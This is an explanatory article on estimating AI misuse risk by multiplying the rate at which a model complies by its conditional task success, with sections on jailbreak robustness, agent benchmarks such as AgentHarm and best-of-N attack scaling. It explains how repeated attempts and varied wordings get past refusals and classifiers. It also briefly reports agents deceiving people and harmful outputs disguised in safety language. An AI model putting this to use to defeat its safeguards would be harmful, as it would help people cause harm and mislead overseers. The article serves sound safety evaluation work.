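# Estimating expected misuse harm from refusal robustness and conditional task success

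## Why misuse risk is split into compliance and success

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm, for example to break into computer systems or to help make a weapon. Developers and governments try to estimate how much a given model adds to that danger, both before and after its release. A model contributes only if it attempts the harmful task instead of refusing, and if its help is good enough to work. Attempting the task is called *compliance*. The chance that a response is correct, given that the model complied, is called *conditional success*. Evaluators usually measure the two with different tests, often on different versions of the model, and then combine the results.

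Two models can have the same overall success rate for different reasons. Suppose testers send each model the same harmful request 1,000 times. Model A refuses 980 times and answers 20 times, 18 of them correctly. Model B answers 900 times, but also gets only 18 right. Both models have an overall success rate of 1.8%.

Making safeguards harder to defeat matters a great deal for Model A but almost nothing for Model B. If someone finds a way to make Model A answer every time, its success rate rises from 1.8% to 90%. Removing Model B's refusals entirely would raise its rate only from 1.8% to 2%, because it rarely succeeds at the task even when it answers. Training Model B to refuse half of what it now answers would still halve its 1.8%, but at most about two percentage points are at stake. Model B's developer should worry more about the next model, which may be just as willing to answer and much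 better at the task.

### The basic terms

Developers keep compliance low mainly through refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, and through separate classifiers that monitor the conversation. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, about one of the company's Claude models, describes these classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for a restricted task or when the main model produces something harmful. An input classifier checks the request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the request and the response together. Either can block the exchange.

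A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safeguards should have stopped. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of requests, so the attacker doesn't have to rebuild it for each one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests safeguards, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which the jailbroken model must also respond as well as it would with no restrictions. Many jailbreaks don't meet that second condition, so a risk estimate should treat the chance that a model complies separately from the chance that its help leads to success.

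A helpful-only model is a version without refusal training or other safeguards, which evaluators use to find out what the model can do. Normal training may not produce one. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers often train for helpfulness and refusal together. In that case, someone has to build the helpful-only version separately.

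The attack success rate, written ASR@N, is the share of harmful requests for which a judge rates at least one of N attempts successful. Depending on the judge, "successful" can mean that the model complied or that its answer was right, so the rate may measure compliance alone or something closer to both compliance and task success.

An expected value is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a 1.8% chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $18,000. Clymer and colleagues define risk as expected large-scale harm, so estimating that harm requires the probability of success.

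### Real models in both positions

Bowen and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on ability and compliance. To measure ability, they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that test dangerous knowledge but sound harmless, so the models almost never refused. To measure compliance, they used a language model to rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had about the same ability, answering 70 to 75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 and scored lower on ability, at 55% and 45% respectively.

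What a developer should do with these results depends on the level of accuracy it considers dangerous. If the threshold is 60%, Bowen and colleagues conclude, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any deployment. For o1, the priorities would be protecting the model's weights (the learned parameters, which a thief could run without the safeguards) and looking for attacks that the tests had missed. The other two models might have been safe even with their weights published. If the threshold is 80%, all four could be deployed, and GPT-4o's readiness to comply would be a warning about its successors. The measurements are rough. Ten to 15% of 39 requests is only four to six, and pure guessing scores 25% on questions with four options, so the product of accuracy and compliance should not be treated as a risk estimate here.

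Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, found a milder version of Model B. They wrote 100 technical prompts that an attacker might give a chat assistant. The leading models of the time usually complied, but their answers were only moderately accurate. They judged the overall risk to be moderate too, partly because the help gave attackers little practical advantage. Practical advantage is separate from compliance and success, and belongs in the calculation of harm.

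More recent models look more like Model A. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable is open to the public and has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has looser safeguards and goes to vetted users. With safeguards off, the model built a working exploit for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in 245 of 250 trials, in a test setting that left out some of the browser's defences. With Fable's safeguards on, an outside firm spent roughly 74 hours and over 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities, and did not get a complete working exploit from Fable alone on any task. The second result alone would not show whether the model was well guarded or bad at writing exploits. The first shows that the model can write them, so preventing misuse depends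 heavily on the safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, again presents one underlying model in two forms.

A low conditional success rate can also disappear between releases. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was well short of being able to run an online influence campaign by itself, and that the fully trained model refused such tasks, so compliance and conditional success were both low. In September the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 on the two campaign scenarios, compared with 23.5 and 26.0 for Opus 5. These scores put Mythos 5.1 within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the scores were near the test's ceiling and the campaign's targets were simulated users, but it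 still weakened the case for relying on a model's inability to run such a campaign.

A developer making a single decision about a single model may need only one of the two measurements. The probability that a model complies and succeeds can never exceed either factor, so convincing evidence that one is tiny is enough to show that the product is tiny. Bowen and colleagues accept that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) can rest on either factor, but they argue that developers need both measurements to plan. Refusal tests on a harmless model show whether the safeguards will work when a dangerous model arrives, and ability tests on a well-guarded model show how bad a breach would be.

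### The chain rule

Take one attempt at one well-defined task. Let C be the event that the model complies and S the event that its response does the task correctly. Then

P(C and S) = P(C) × P(S | C),

where the vertical bar means "given". The usual shorthand is p for the first factor and q for the second, so the chance that a single attempt yields a working answer is pq.

Model A's counts show why this holds. Of 1,000 attempts, 20 got compliance and 18 got a correct answer, and

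18/1,000 = (20/1,000) × (18/20) = 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018.

The 20 cancels. For Model B the same step gives 0.90 × 0.02, again 0.018. The chain rule is an identity for a single well-defined event, so it holds for any model and any attack and does not require compliance and success to be independent. Independence would matter only if someone replaced q with a success rate from a different set of responses.

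In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the same two quantities for eight jailbreaks. They made models refuse questions on harmless subjects with known answers, such as school mathematics, so that they could check every jailbroken answer. Their jailbreak success rate, which corresponds to p, is the probability that the model does not refuse. Their utility, which corresponds to q, is the probability that the answer is correct given that the model did not refuse. They condition on non-refusal so that a jailbreak that often fails to overcome refusal is not mistaken for one that produces bad answers.

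Evaluators can sometimes count successes directly instead of measuring the two factors, as the testers did with the two imaginary models. But a well-guarded model gives very few compliant responses to study. If 18 out of 20 compliant responses are correct, the true q could be anywhere from roughly 70% to 97%. Model A complies only 2% of the time, so collecting 1,000 compliant responses from it would take about 50,000 attempts, while a helpful-only version can supply that many in 1,000 attempts. Evaluators therefore tend to measure p on the guarded model and q on an unguarded one. Because the two factors then come from different versions of the model, their product is an estimate that can be wrong.

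### How the estimate can go wrong

Both p and q are specific to a task, so the estimate depends on how well the tests match the event of interest. Clymer and colleagues have specialists build a set of requests to represent the path to harm, and they require the developer to defend the claim that the set is representative. Lukošiūtė and Swanda complain that many cybersecurity tests use requests that real attackers would rarely make. The two measurements must also come from the same tasks. For example, the 98% success rate on Firefox and the 74 hours of failed attempts on other software cannot be multiplied together. Averaging p and q over many tasks before multiplying can also give the wrong answer if the two are correlated across tasks.

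Compliance also depends on who is asking. Clymer and colleagues model a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and require testers to be at least as capable and well equipped. A more skilled attacker would have a higher p against the same safeguards. AISI reports that the time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. So p may be very different for an attacker with one afternoon than for one with several weeks.

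Tests without a determined attacker do not measure p under attack. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests in one coding test, where Anthropic ran 61 fixed prompts ten times each without the additional safeguards it may apply in deployment. The remaining 9.7% cannot be used as p for Fable under attack, because those safeguards would lower it and a good jailbreak would raise it. Counts of blocked requests in ordinary use do not measure p either. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Anthropic says the safeguards are equally robust. Both can be true if most of the blocks that disappeared had been on harmless requests.

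The 1.8% rate is per attempt. If 50 attempts were independent, the chance of at least one working answer would be 1 − 0.982^50, or about 60%. Real attempts are seldom independent, because attackers learn from failures and reuse whatever worked, but an estimate of misuse risk still depends heavily on the number of attempts.

The value of q also depends on which model it is measured on, because jailbroken models often answer worse than unrestricted ones. Nikolić and colleagues call the fraction of normal accuracy that is lost the jailbreak tax, and found that it ranged from almost nothing to 92% depending on the attack. Suppose the developer of Model A had taken q = 0.90 from a helpful-only version instead of examining the 20 compliant answers. If the jailbreak halved the model's accuracy, the true q would be 0.45 and the true success rate 0.9%, half the estimate.

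That error overstates the risk, which a cautious developer may not mind, but other errors can understate it. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. The measured q is too low wherever this happens, though Anthropic does not think it changed its conclusions.

The model that answers may not even be the one under test. When Fable's classifiers block a request, on most interfaces an older and weaker model answers instead. With Fable 5.2, according to Help Net Security, that model is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Suppose Model A's developer did the same with its 980 blocked requests, and the older model attempted 100 of them and got 5 right. The attacker would then have 23 working answers per 1,000 attempts instead of 18, and the evaluator would need a separate p and q for each route:

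(0.02 × 0.90) + (0.10 × 0.05) = 0.023.

Whether the extra five add any risk depends on what the attacker could have obtained anyway. Anthropic argues that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because its classifiers fired consistently across the capability tests and Opus 4.8 answered instead. That argument holds for requests the classifiers catch, but if a request gets past them, the relevant q is Fable 5.1's, minus any accuracy it loses because of the jailbreak.

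## Deciding what counts as compliance and what counts as success

An evaluator first fixes the task, the attacker and the rule for scoring a response, and keeps all three the same when measuring p and q, because p and q have to describe the same attempts.

A model's measured refusal rate can depend heavily on the interface. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in an ordinary conversation and in an agent setting, where the models could call software tools. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of the requests in conversation and only 9.6% with tools. Gemma-4-12B changed least, from 93.5% to 78.0%. Some of the gap may come from scoring, since a language model judged the conversations while a program checked the agent runs for calls to the relevant tools. Either way, p from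 a chat test can't be combined with q from an agent test.

Measured compliance and success also depend on the attacker. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) compared a single harmful prompt with a simulated attacker who could hold a conversation and try up to ten plans. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score for harmful work rose from 16.0 to 32.3 out of 100, and Qwen3-Next's from 35.1 to 72.7. The higher figures use the best score from all the plans tried, so they describe a series of attempts and can't be used as a per-attempt rate.

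### How AgentHarm scores an agent

Both studies took their tasks from *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of openly malicious requests for agents. It has 110 base tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment, expanded to 440 by varying the amount of detail and adding hints about which tool to call first. Each task needs two to eight tools, which are simulated, so the email tool, for instance, sends nothing. Every harmful task also has a harmless version, used to measure how well the model does similar work when it has little reason to refuse.

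Each task has its own handwritten checklist. In one fraud task, the agent has to find a supplier of forged passports and email an order. The checks cover whether it called all the necessary tools, called them in the right order, wrote to the right address and asked for the right thing. Only the last check uses a language model as a judge. A run that passes only some checks gets partial credit.

The benchmark reports three figures. The *harm score* is the average checklist score over all runs. The *refusal rate* is the share of runs in which a separate judge finds a refusal in any of the agent's messages. The *non-refusal harm score* is the average checklist score over the runs without a refusal. If refused runs earn nothing, then

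harm score = (1 − refusal rate) × non-refusal harm score.

When attacked with a jailbreak template, GPT-4o refused 13.6% of the tasks and had a non-refusal harm score of 84.2%. The formula gives (1 − 0.136) × 0.842 ≈ 0.727, which matches the reported harm score of 72.7%.

The formula fails when refused runs earn credit. Under the benchmark's other attack, Claude 3 Opus refused 84.5% of the tasks and had a non-refusal harm score of 84.0%. Multiplying that score by the 15.5% of tasks it didn't refuse gives 0.130, but the reported harm score is 0.295. The difference implies that refused runs averaged about 0.195 each, presumably for work the agent did before refusing, and accounted for more than half of the total.

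Newer models have long since replaced the ones in the 2024 paper. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, ran 176 of the tasks on later models, with and without a simple jailbreak. Without it, the harm score was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 10.1% for GPT 5.2 and 51.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The jailbreak raised GPT 5.2 to 23.7% and Gemini 3 Flash to 55.9%. Results for four other models show how refusals and harm scores moved together or apart:

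| Model | Refusal rate, no attack | Refusal rate, jailbreak | Harm score, no attack | Harm score, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 47.7% | 0.0% | 38.9% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 44.9% | 23.3% | 22.8% |
| GPT 5-mini | 44.3% | 70.5% | 16.0% | 13.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.6% | 94.9% | 10.2% | 4.3% |

These models also have successors now, but their results are still useful. Gemini 3 Pro refused much less under the jailbreak, but its harm score hardly changed, so its non-refused runs probably scored lower on average. Without an attack, GPT 5-mini did not refuse in 55.7% of runs, yet its harm score was only 16.0%. Those runs therefore averaged at most 0.29, compared with about 0.75 on the harmless tasks. Many of them apparently contained neither a detectable refusal nor competent help.

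### Answers that are neither refusals nor help

*Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam et al., 2026) describes a reply that starts as if the model will help, then advises the user to consult a professional. An evaluator can count this reply as a refusal or as compliance that fails. The overall success rate is the same either way, as long as the evaluator makes the same choice for both p and q.

Suppose a model gives 40 refusals, 30 evasive replies and 30 genuine attempts, and 15 of the attempts succeed. The overall success rate is 0.15 whether evasive replies count as compliance (0.60 × 0.25) or as refusals (0.30 × 0.50). But combining the compliance rate p from the first calculation with the conditional success rate q from the second gives 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, double the true rate. This mistake is easy to make because p often comes from a judge that only detects refusals, while q often comes from a helpful-only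 model that rarely evades. Counting evasive replies as non-compliance is more consistent, since compliance means attempting the task.

Some evaluations report more than one attack success rate. *MUSE* (2026) sorts responses into compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and non-response. Its strict rate counts only full compliance, and its looser rate also counts partial compliance.

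Automated judges can miss evasions, and they can also label harmful outputs as refusals. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) found that a small judge model missed cases where GPT-5 proposed a harmless alternative, so they switched to a larger judge with stricter instructions. In *ANCHOR* (2026), an automated judge labelled two GPT-5.2 runs as refusals, but a manual check found complete harmful outputs written in safety-minded language. Refusal rates from different versions of AgentHarm's refusal judge are also not strictly comparable, because its wording has changed. The version in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) has a separate rule for short replies with a subtle refusal, which the 2024 version lacked.

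### Runs that stop partway

An agent can do part of the work and then refuse. AgentHarm labels such a run a refusal because one refusing message is enough. MUSE labels a whole conversation by its most compliant turn, so it would count the same behaviour as full or partial compliance.

MUSE's approach is the better starting point for estimating pq. The product equals the overall success rate only if every successful run counts as compliant, including one in which the agent does the harm in its fifth step and apologises in its sixth. But a run shouldn't count as compliant just because the agent did something before refusing. In a case from *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), an agent looked up public background information and saved some notes, then refused to create a fake identity or send a deceptive email.

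A workable rule is to mark in advance the first step of each task that is itself harmful, and to count a run as compliant if the agent takes that step. Which step that is depends on the task. Hadeliya and colleagues point out that even early steps such as gathering information can do damage, for example when the task is to steal data.

A response that a classifier blocks counts as non-compliance, because p describes the model with its safeguards in place. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), an evaluation of security agents, counts blocks by the provider's content filter together with the model's own refusals. But in one of its two benchmarks, a run can contain a block and still earn points if a later or retried attempt gives the right answer. So an evaluator has to decide whether "attempt" means one response or a whole run with retries.

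Some runs end without a refusal or a result. In *SEAM* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, GPT-6.1-sol at high reasoning effort almost never took the harmful action, but it also hit the step limit in 94.7% of those runs, typically while cycling through the same few pages. Counting the unfinished runs as refusals would attribute to the safeguards what may be due to a lack of ability or time, and *SEAM* does not treat the low rate as extra evidence of safety. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) avoids this problem by putting indeterminate runs in a separate category.

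### Which runs belong in the denominator

With this many possible outcomes, reporting each as a share of all attempts is clearest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, which tested agents operating a real phone while a person approved every action and held back the final harmful one. They sorted each model's 50 runs into successes, refusals and other failures, and divided the numbers of successes and refusals by 50. They did not calculate a completion rate for non-refused runs alone. GPT-5.4-medium succeeded 3 times and refused 38 times, leaving 9 other failures.

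An AgentHarm-style conditional rate would use only the 12 runs without a refusal, giving 3/12, or 25%. This is a valid q as long as p is the share of full runs without a refusal, since 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.06, the 6% that Sun and colleagues report. But it leaves out whatever the agent did before refusing in the other 38 runs, and 12 runs is a very small sample. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) similarly reports that Mistral-7B's responses were harmful 100% of the time when it called a tool, but the model made only 23 such calls.

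Mismatched denominators can make the estimate too high or too low. Sun and colleagues also measured how often each model refused at the first step on a larger set of 1,381 requests, and GPT-5.4-medium refused 37.9% of them. Taking p from that test and q from the 12 full runs would give 0.621 × 0.25 ≈ 0.155, more than twice the measured success rate of 6%. Multiplying the 24% of runs without a refusal by that 6% would give 0.014, which is too low because the 6% already reflects the refusals.

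How refusals are scored can change a ranking. *SecRespond* (2026) tests how well agents respond to break-ins on ten simulated networks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt on one network, so its overall scores average only the other nine. On one of the benchmark's two measures, it scored 79.0, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6's 78.2 over all ten. Counting the refused network as zero would lower Opus 4.7's score to 71.1 and put it behind Opus 4.6. That lower score is closer to what a user would get, while 79.0 is closer to a measure of the model's ability.

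*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by publishing both rates. In one of its experiments, a model refused in 77 of 124 runs. If none of the refused runs succeeded, the success rate over the remaining 47 is about 2.6 times the rate over all 124.

### Counting quality twice

An attack success rate whose judge requires a useful answer already includes at least part of q. If the judge's criterion for a useful answer matches the evaluator's criterion for success, the rate estimates pq, and multiplying it by q again gives pq², which is too low.

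Chen and colleagues measured attack success rate and usefulness for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, on 120 requests from the AdvBench benchmark. The attack success rate comes from the benchmark's own method, and such methods mostly search for refusal phrases or ask a language model to judge. The usefulness judge looks for specific, actionable information. With no jailbreak, the attack success rate was 0.28 and the usefulness score was 0.05.

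If usefulness is a yes-or-no judgement and both figures are averages over all requests, then 0.05/0.28, or about 18%, of the responses that passed as successful attacks were useful. Multiplying 0.28 by 0.18 gives the correct value, 0.05. An evaluator who used the usefulness judge to define attack success would start from 0.05 instead, and multiplying that by 0.18 would give 0.009, less than a fifth of the correct value.

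If the 0.05 were instead an average over only the successful attacks, the overall rate would be 0.28 × 0.05 = 0.014. The two readings differ by a factor of about 3.6, so an evaluator needs to know which attacks the average covers before using such a score.

*Speak Easy* (Chan, Ri and colleagues, 2025) defines a HarmScore that is zero for a refusal and otherwise the geometric mean of two ratings, for how actionable and how informative the response is. Multiplying a model's average HarmScore by p would therefore penalise the model twice for refusing.

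A useful-looking answer can also be wrong. When rating how informative a response is, Chan and colleagues give priority to relevance over correctness. If the evaluator's definition of success requires a correct answer, the calculation needs another factor. Let U be the event that the judge rates a compliant response useful, and assume that only useful responses can succeed. Then

P(S) = P(C) × P(U | C) × P(S | C and U).

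If half of the useful AdvBench answers were correct, the overall rate would be 0.28 × 0.18 × 0.50, or about 0.025.

### Why a rubric score is not a probability

Two agents might each do ten runs of a task with four checks. One passes all four checks in five runs and none in the rest. The other passes two checks in every run. Both have an average score of 0.50, but the first completes the task half the time and the second never does. Using 0.50 as q for both would mean rating them as equally dangerous.

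Real scores also diverge in this way. Talokar and colleagues report AgentHarm's checklist score alongside an attack success rate, the share of requests for which the agent completes every phase of at least one of the attacker's plans. When the prompts had no hints about tools, GPT-5.1 had an attack success rate of 49.8% and a checklist score of 31.4 out of 100. With hints, the success rate was 38.6% and the checklist score 36.7. Neither change is certain given the margins of error, but the gap between the two measures without hints is large, partly because some models completed phases from their own knowledge, without making the tool calls on the checklist. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without hints, the order was reversed, with a success rate of 25.9% and a checklist score of 30.4.

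GPT-4o's harm score of 72.7% is an average score, not the share of tasks it completed. The formula correctly splits that average into two parts, but the second part is an average amount of credit. To get q, an evaluator has to set a pass mark before testing and calculate the share of compliant runs that reach it.

For a run to count as a success, it makes more sense to require only the checks that are necessary for the harm to happen than to require full marks. Andriushchenko and colleagues warn that a perfectly successful run can score below 100% because some of the criteria are open-ended. In the passport task, the email has to reach the forger and ask for the right document, but the order in which the agent called its tools may not matter.

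## Measuring compliance over repeated attempts

An attacker who is refused can try again. Evaluators therefore want to know how the chance of compliance grows with the number of attempts, N, and they usually want to predict it for more attempts than they can run. N counts attempts regardless of how long they take. In this section, p is the chance that a single attempt passes the study's judge, which in most cases measures something closer to compliance than to task success.

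### Many attempts at one request

Suppose that every attempt at a request has the same chance p of success and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives an example with p = 0.01. The chance of at least one success is 1% for a single attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 400. The model is equally robust on every attempt, but each further attempt multiplies the chance that all attempts fail by 0.99, so that chance falls exponentially.

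Even without a jailbreak, repeating a harmful request can make a model much more likely to comply at least once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When each model gave one response per request, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. They then randomly sampled 10,000 responses per request. Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%, despite their equal starting rates, while Olmo-3-7B rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

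If an attacker learns from failures, p rises and the formula's figure is too low. If the attempts share something, such as the wording of the request, the figure is too high. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) shows that drawing many responses to one randomly chosen wording is never more likely to succeed at least once than drawing each response from a new randomly chosen wording. Suppose half the possible wordings have p = 0.02 and the other half never work, so that the average is 0.01. A hundred random wordings, tried once each, succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. A hundred responses to one random wording succeed at least once with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.98^100), or 43%, because half the time the attacker has picked a wording that never works.

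Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to record a false success. If a judge wrongly marks a harmless response as a success with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^N. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 would hardly affect single-attempt results, but after 1,000 attempts the judge would report a success on 63% of requests that had produced only harmless responses.

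### Averaging over requests with different p

A test set contains easy and hard requests. If request i has its own chance p_i, the attack success rate is the average of the separate results:

ASR@N = average over i of [1 − (1 − p_i)^N].

Averaging the p_i before applying the formula gives a different answer. For example, if one request has p = 0.18 and another never works, their average p is 0.09. After 100 attempts at each, the first has almost certainly succeeded and the second has not, so ASR@100 is 50%. Putting 0.09 into the single-request formula gives more than 99.9%.

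For N above 1, putting the average p into 1 − (1 − p)^N overstates ASR@N unless every request has the same p. The curve flattens as p rises, so requests with a high p add too little to ASR@N to offset those with a low p. The size of the error depends on how p varies across requests, especially on how many have a p close to zero.

### Why the average can follow a power law

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues found in a study of best-of-N jailbreaking that the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell roughly as a power of N. When the success rate is near 1, its negative logarithm is almost the same as the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. Call this the surviving share. The pattern then says that

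1 − ASR@N ≈ a × N^(−b),

for constants a and b that depend on the model and the attack. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in N multiplies the surviving share by the same factor. With b = 0.4 that factor is 10^(−0.4), or about 0.40. This is far slower than an exponential, where every single extra attempt multiplies the share by the same factor.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this puzzling because each request should follow its own exponential. Each of the 159 requests from the 2024 data did so when they plotted them individually, yet for most of the models the average over the same requests followed a power law.

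The explanation lies in the hardest requests. Let f(p) be the density of p across requests, meaning how thickly the requests are spread around each value. Then

1 − ASR@N = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp.

When N is large, (1 − p)^N is practically zero except where p is very small, and there it is close to e^(−Np). Suppose that near zero the density is itself a power of p, f(p) ≈ C × p^(b−1). The integral then comes to

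1 − ASR@N ≈ C × Γ(b) × N^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole. Put less formally, the requests that survive N attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/N. If the share of requests below 1/N shrinks as a power of N, the surviving share does too. Easy requests drop out quickly and leave harder ones behind, so the average slows down even though no individual request does.

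Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power-law density near zero produces a power law in N and that, under mild technical conditions, a power law in N implies such a density. This also explains an exception in the 2024 data, where the attack's success rate against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. The attack had succeeded on every request within the sampling budget, so no long tail of very hard requests slowed the average down.

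So the exponent b depends on the set of requests as much as on the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers may create the pattern by choosing problems that vary widely in difficulty. An evaluator who replaced the easy half of a test set with harder requests could get a different exponent from the same model.

Their result also suggests a better way to forecast. The usual method is to draw a line through the measured success rates on logarithmic axes and extend it. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fitted a distribution to the single-attempt success rates and calculated the curve from that. On synthetic data with a known exponent, the relative error was about ten times smaller. Part of the gain comes from using the requests that never succeeded. With 100 attempts per request, a request with a p of 0.001 usually has no successes, so it looks the same as one with a p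 of zero. The evaluator can't measure p for each of these requests, but can count them and choose a distribution that puts the right share of requests in the range too low to measure.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an estimator called SABER. It assumes that p follows a Beta distribution across requests. This flexible distribution on the range from 0 to 1 has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). Near zero its density is proportional to p^(α−1), so α corresponds to the exponent b. A small α means that many requests are very hard.

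The method has three steps:

1. Collect. Make n attempts at each request and count the successes.
2. Fit. Find the α and β that make the observed counts most likely.
3. Extrapolate. Calculate ASR@N for the larger N from the fitted values.

The second step fits the counts directly rather than first converting them into success rates. With rates, a request with no successes in 100 attempts would have an estimated p of zero, so its predicted chance of success in N attempts would be zero for any N. But 100 straight failures are compatible at the usual 95% level with a p as high as 3%, which would make success almost certain within 1,000 attempts. Fitting the counts allows for the whole range of small values of p.

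Under the Beta assumption there is an exact formula for ASR@N,

ASR@N = 1 − [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N)] / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N)],

and for large N it simplifies to

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α).

Feng and colleagues mostly use a third version, which starts from the success rate that the evaluator has already measured at n attempts:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

This anchored formula does not need β. Because it starts from a measurement, it also corrects for some of the mismatch between the data and a Beta distribution.

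Take α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation. The average p is 0.4/4.4, so ASR@1 is about 9%. The ratio Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69. The exact formula gives 74% at 100 attempts and 89% at 1,000, and the large-N version is within half a point of it at both. The anchored formula gets almost the same answer from the 100-attempt result alone:

1 − 0.264 × (100/1,000)^0.4 = 1 − 0.264 × 0.398 ≈ 0.895.

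With the 9% average, the single-request formula would predict that over 99.9% of requests are broken after 100 attempts, when more than a quarter are still unbroken. It would also predict that 32 attempts are enough to reach 95%, whereas the large-N formula gives about 6,600.

The 99.9% figure applies to an attacker who picks a new request at random for every attempt and is content if any of them works. Each attempt then has a 9% chance of working, and Feng and colleagues confirm that the simple formula applies. For an attacker who wants one particular thing, the chance on each attempt is that request's own p. An evaluator has to decide which of these attackers the estimate describes before choosing a formula.

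#### How accurate the predictions were

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, using all 12 combinations of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. They ran 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR@1000, then gave SABER a random 100 of them. Its predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The paper's introduction gives this figure as 1.25, but the 12 errors in the results table average 1.66.

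For comparison, they calculated a success rate for each request from the same 100 attempts and put it into the single-request formula. The resulting predictions were off by 12.04 points on average. One was exactly right and the rest were too low, because the method predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. It predicts that a request with even one success will succeed within 1,000 attempts, so its estimate is roughly the same as ASR@100. For an attack called ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini, under one of the judges, it predicted 63.4%, while SABER predicted 74.3% and the true figure was 75.2%.

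SABER also tends to underestimate risk. Its prediction was too low in nine of the 12 combinations, and in the worst case it predicted 82.5% when the true value was 88.6%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency but do not identify its cause. They also tested whether the Beta distribution fitted the data. Nine combinations passed, two failed and one was marginal. The marginal combination had the largest prediction error, but predictions for the two that failed were still accurate, with errors of 0.5 and 2.3 percentage points.

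The precision of the estimate also depends on how an evaluator divides a fixed number of attempts among requests. In the simulation with α = 0.4 and β = 4, 10,000 attempts gave the most precise estimate of α when spread over about 1,000 requests at ten attempts each. Repeating a few requests many times gives a precise compliance rate for each, but little information about how much the rate varies across requests. Most test sets have far fewer than 1,000 requests, though, and once an evaluator has used all of them, any remaining attempts have to be repeats.

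#### When the weaker attack becomes the stronger one

Attacks may rank differently after many attempts than after one. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack called Text Augmentation had a lower ASR@1 than ADV-LLM but a higher ASR@15. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

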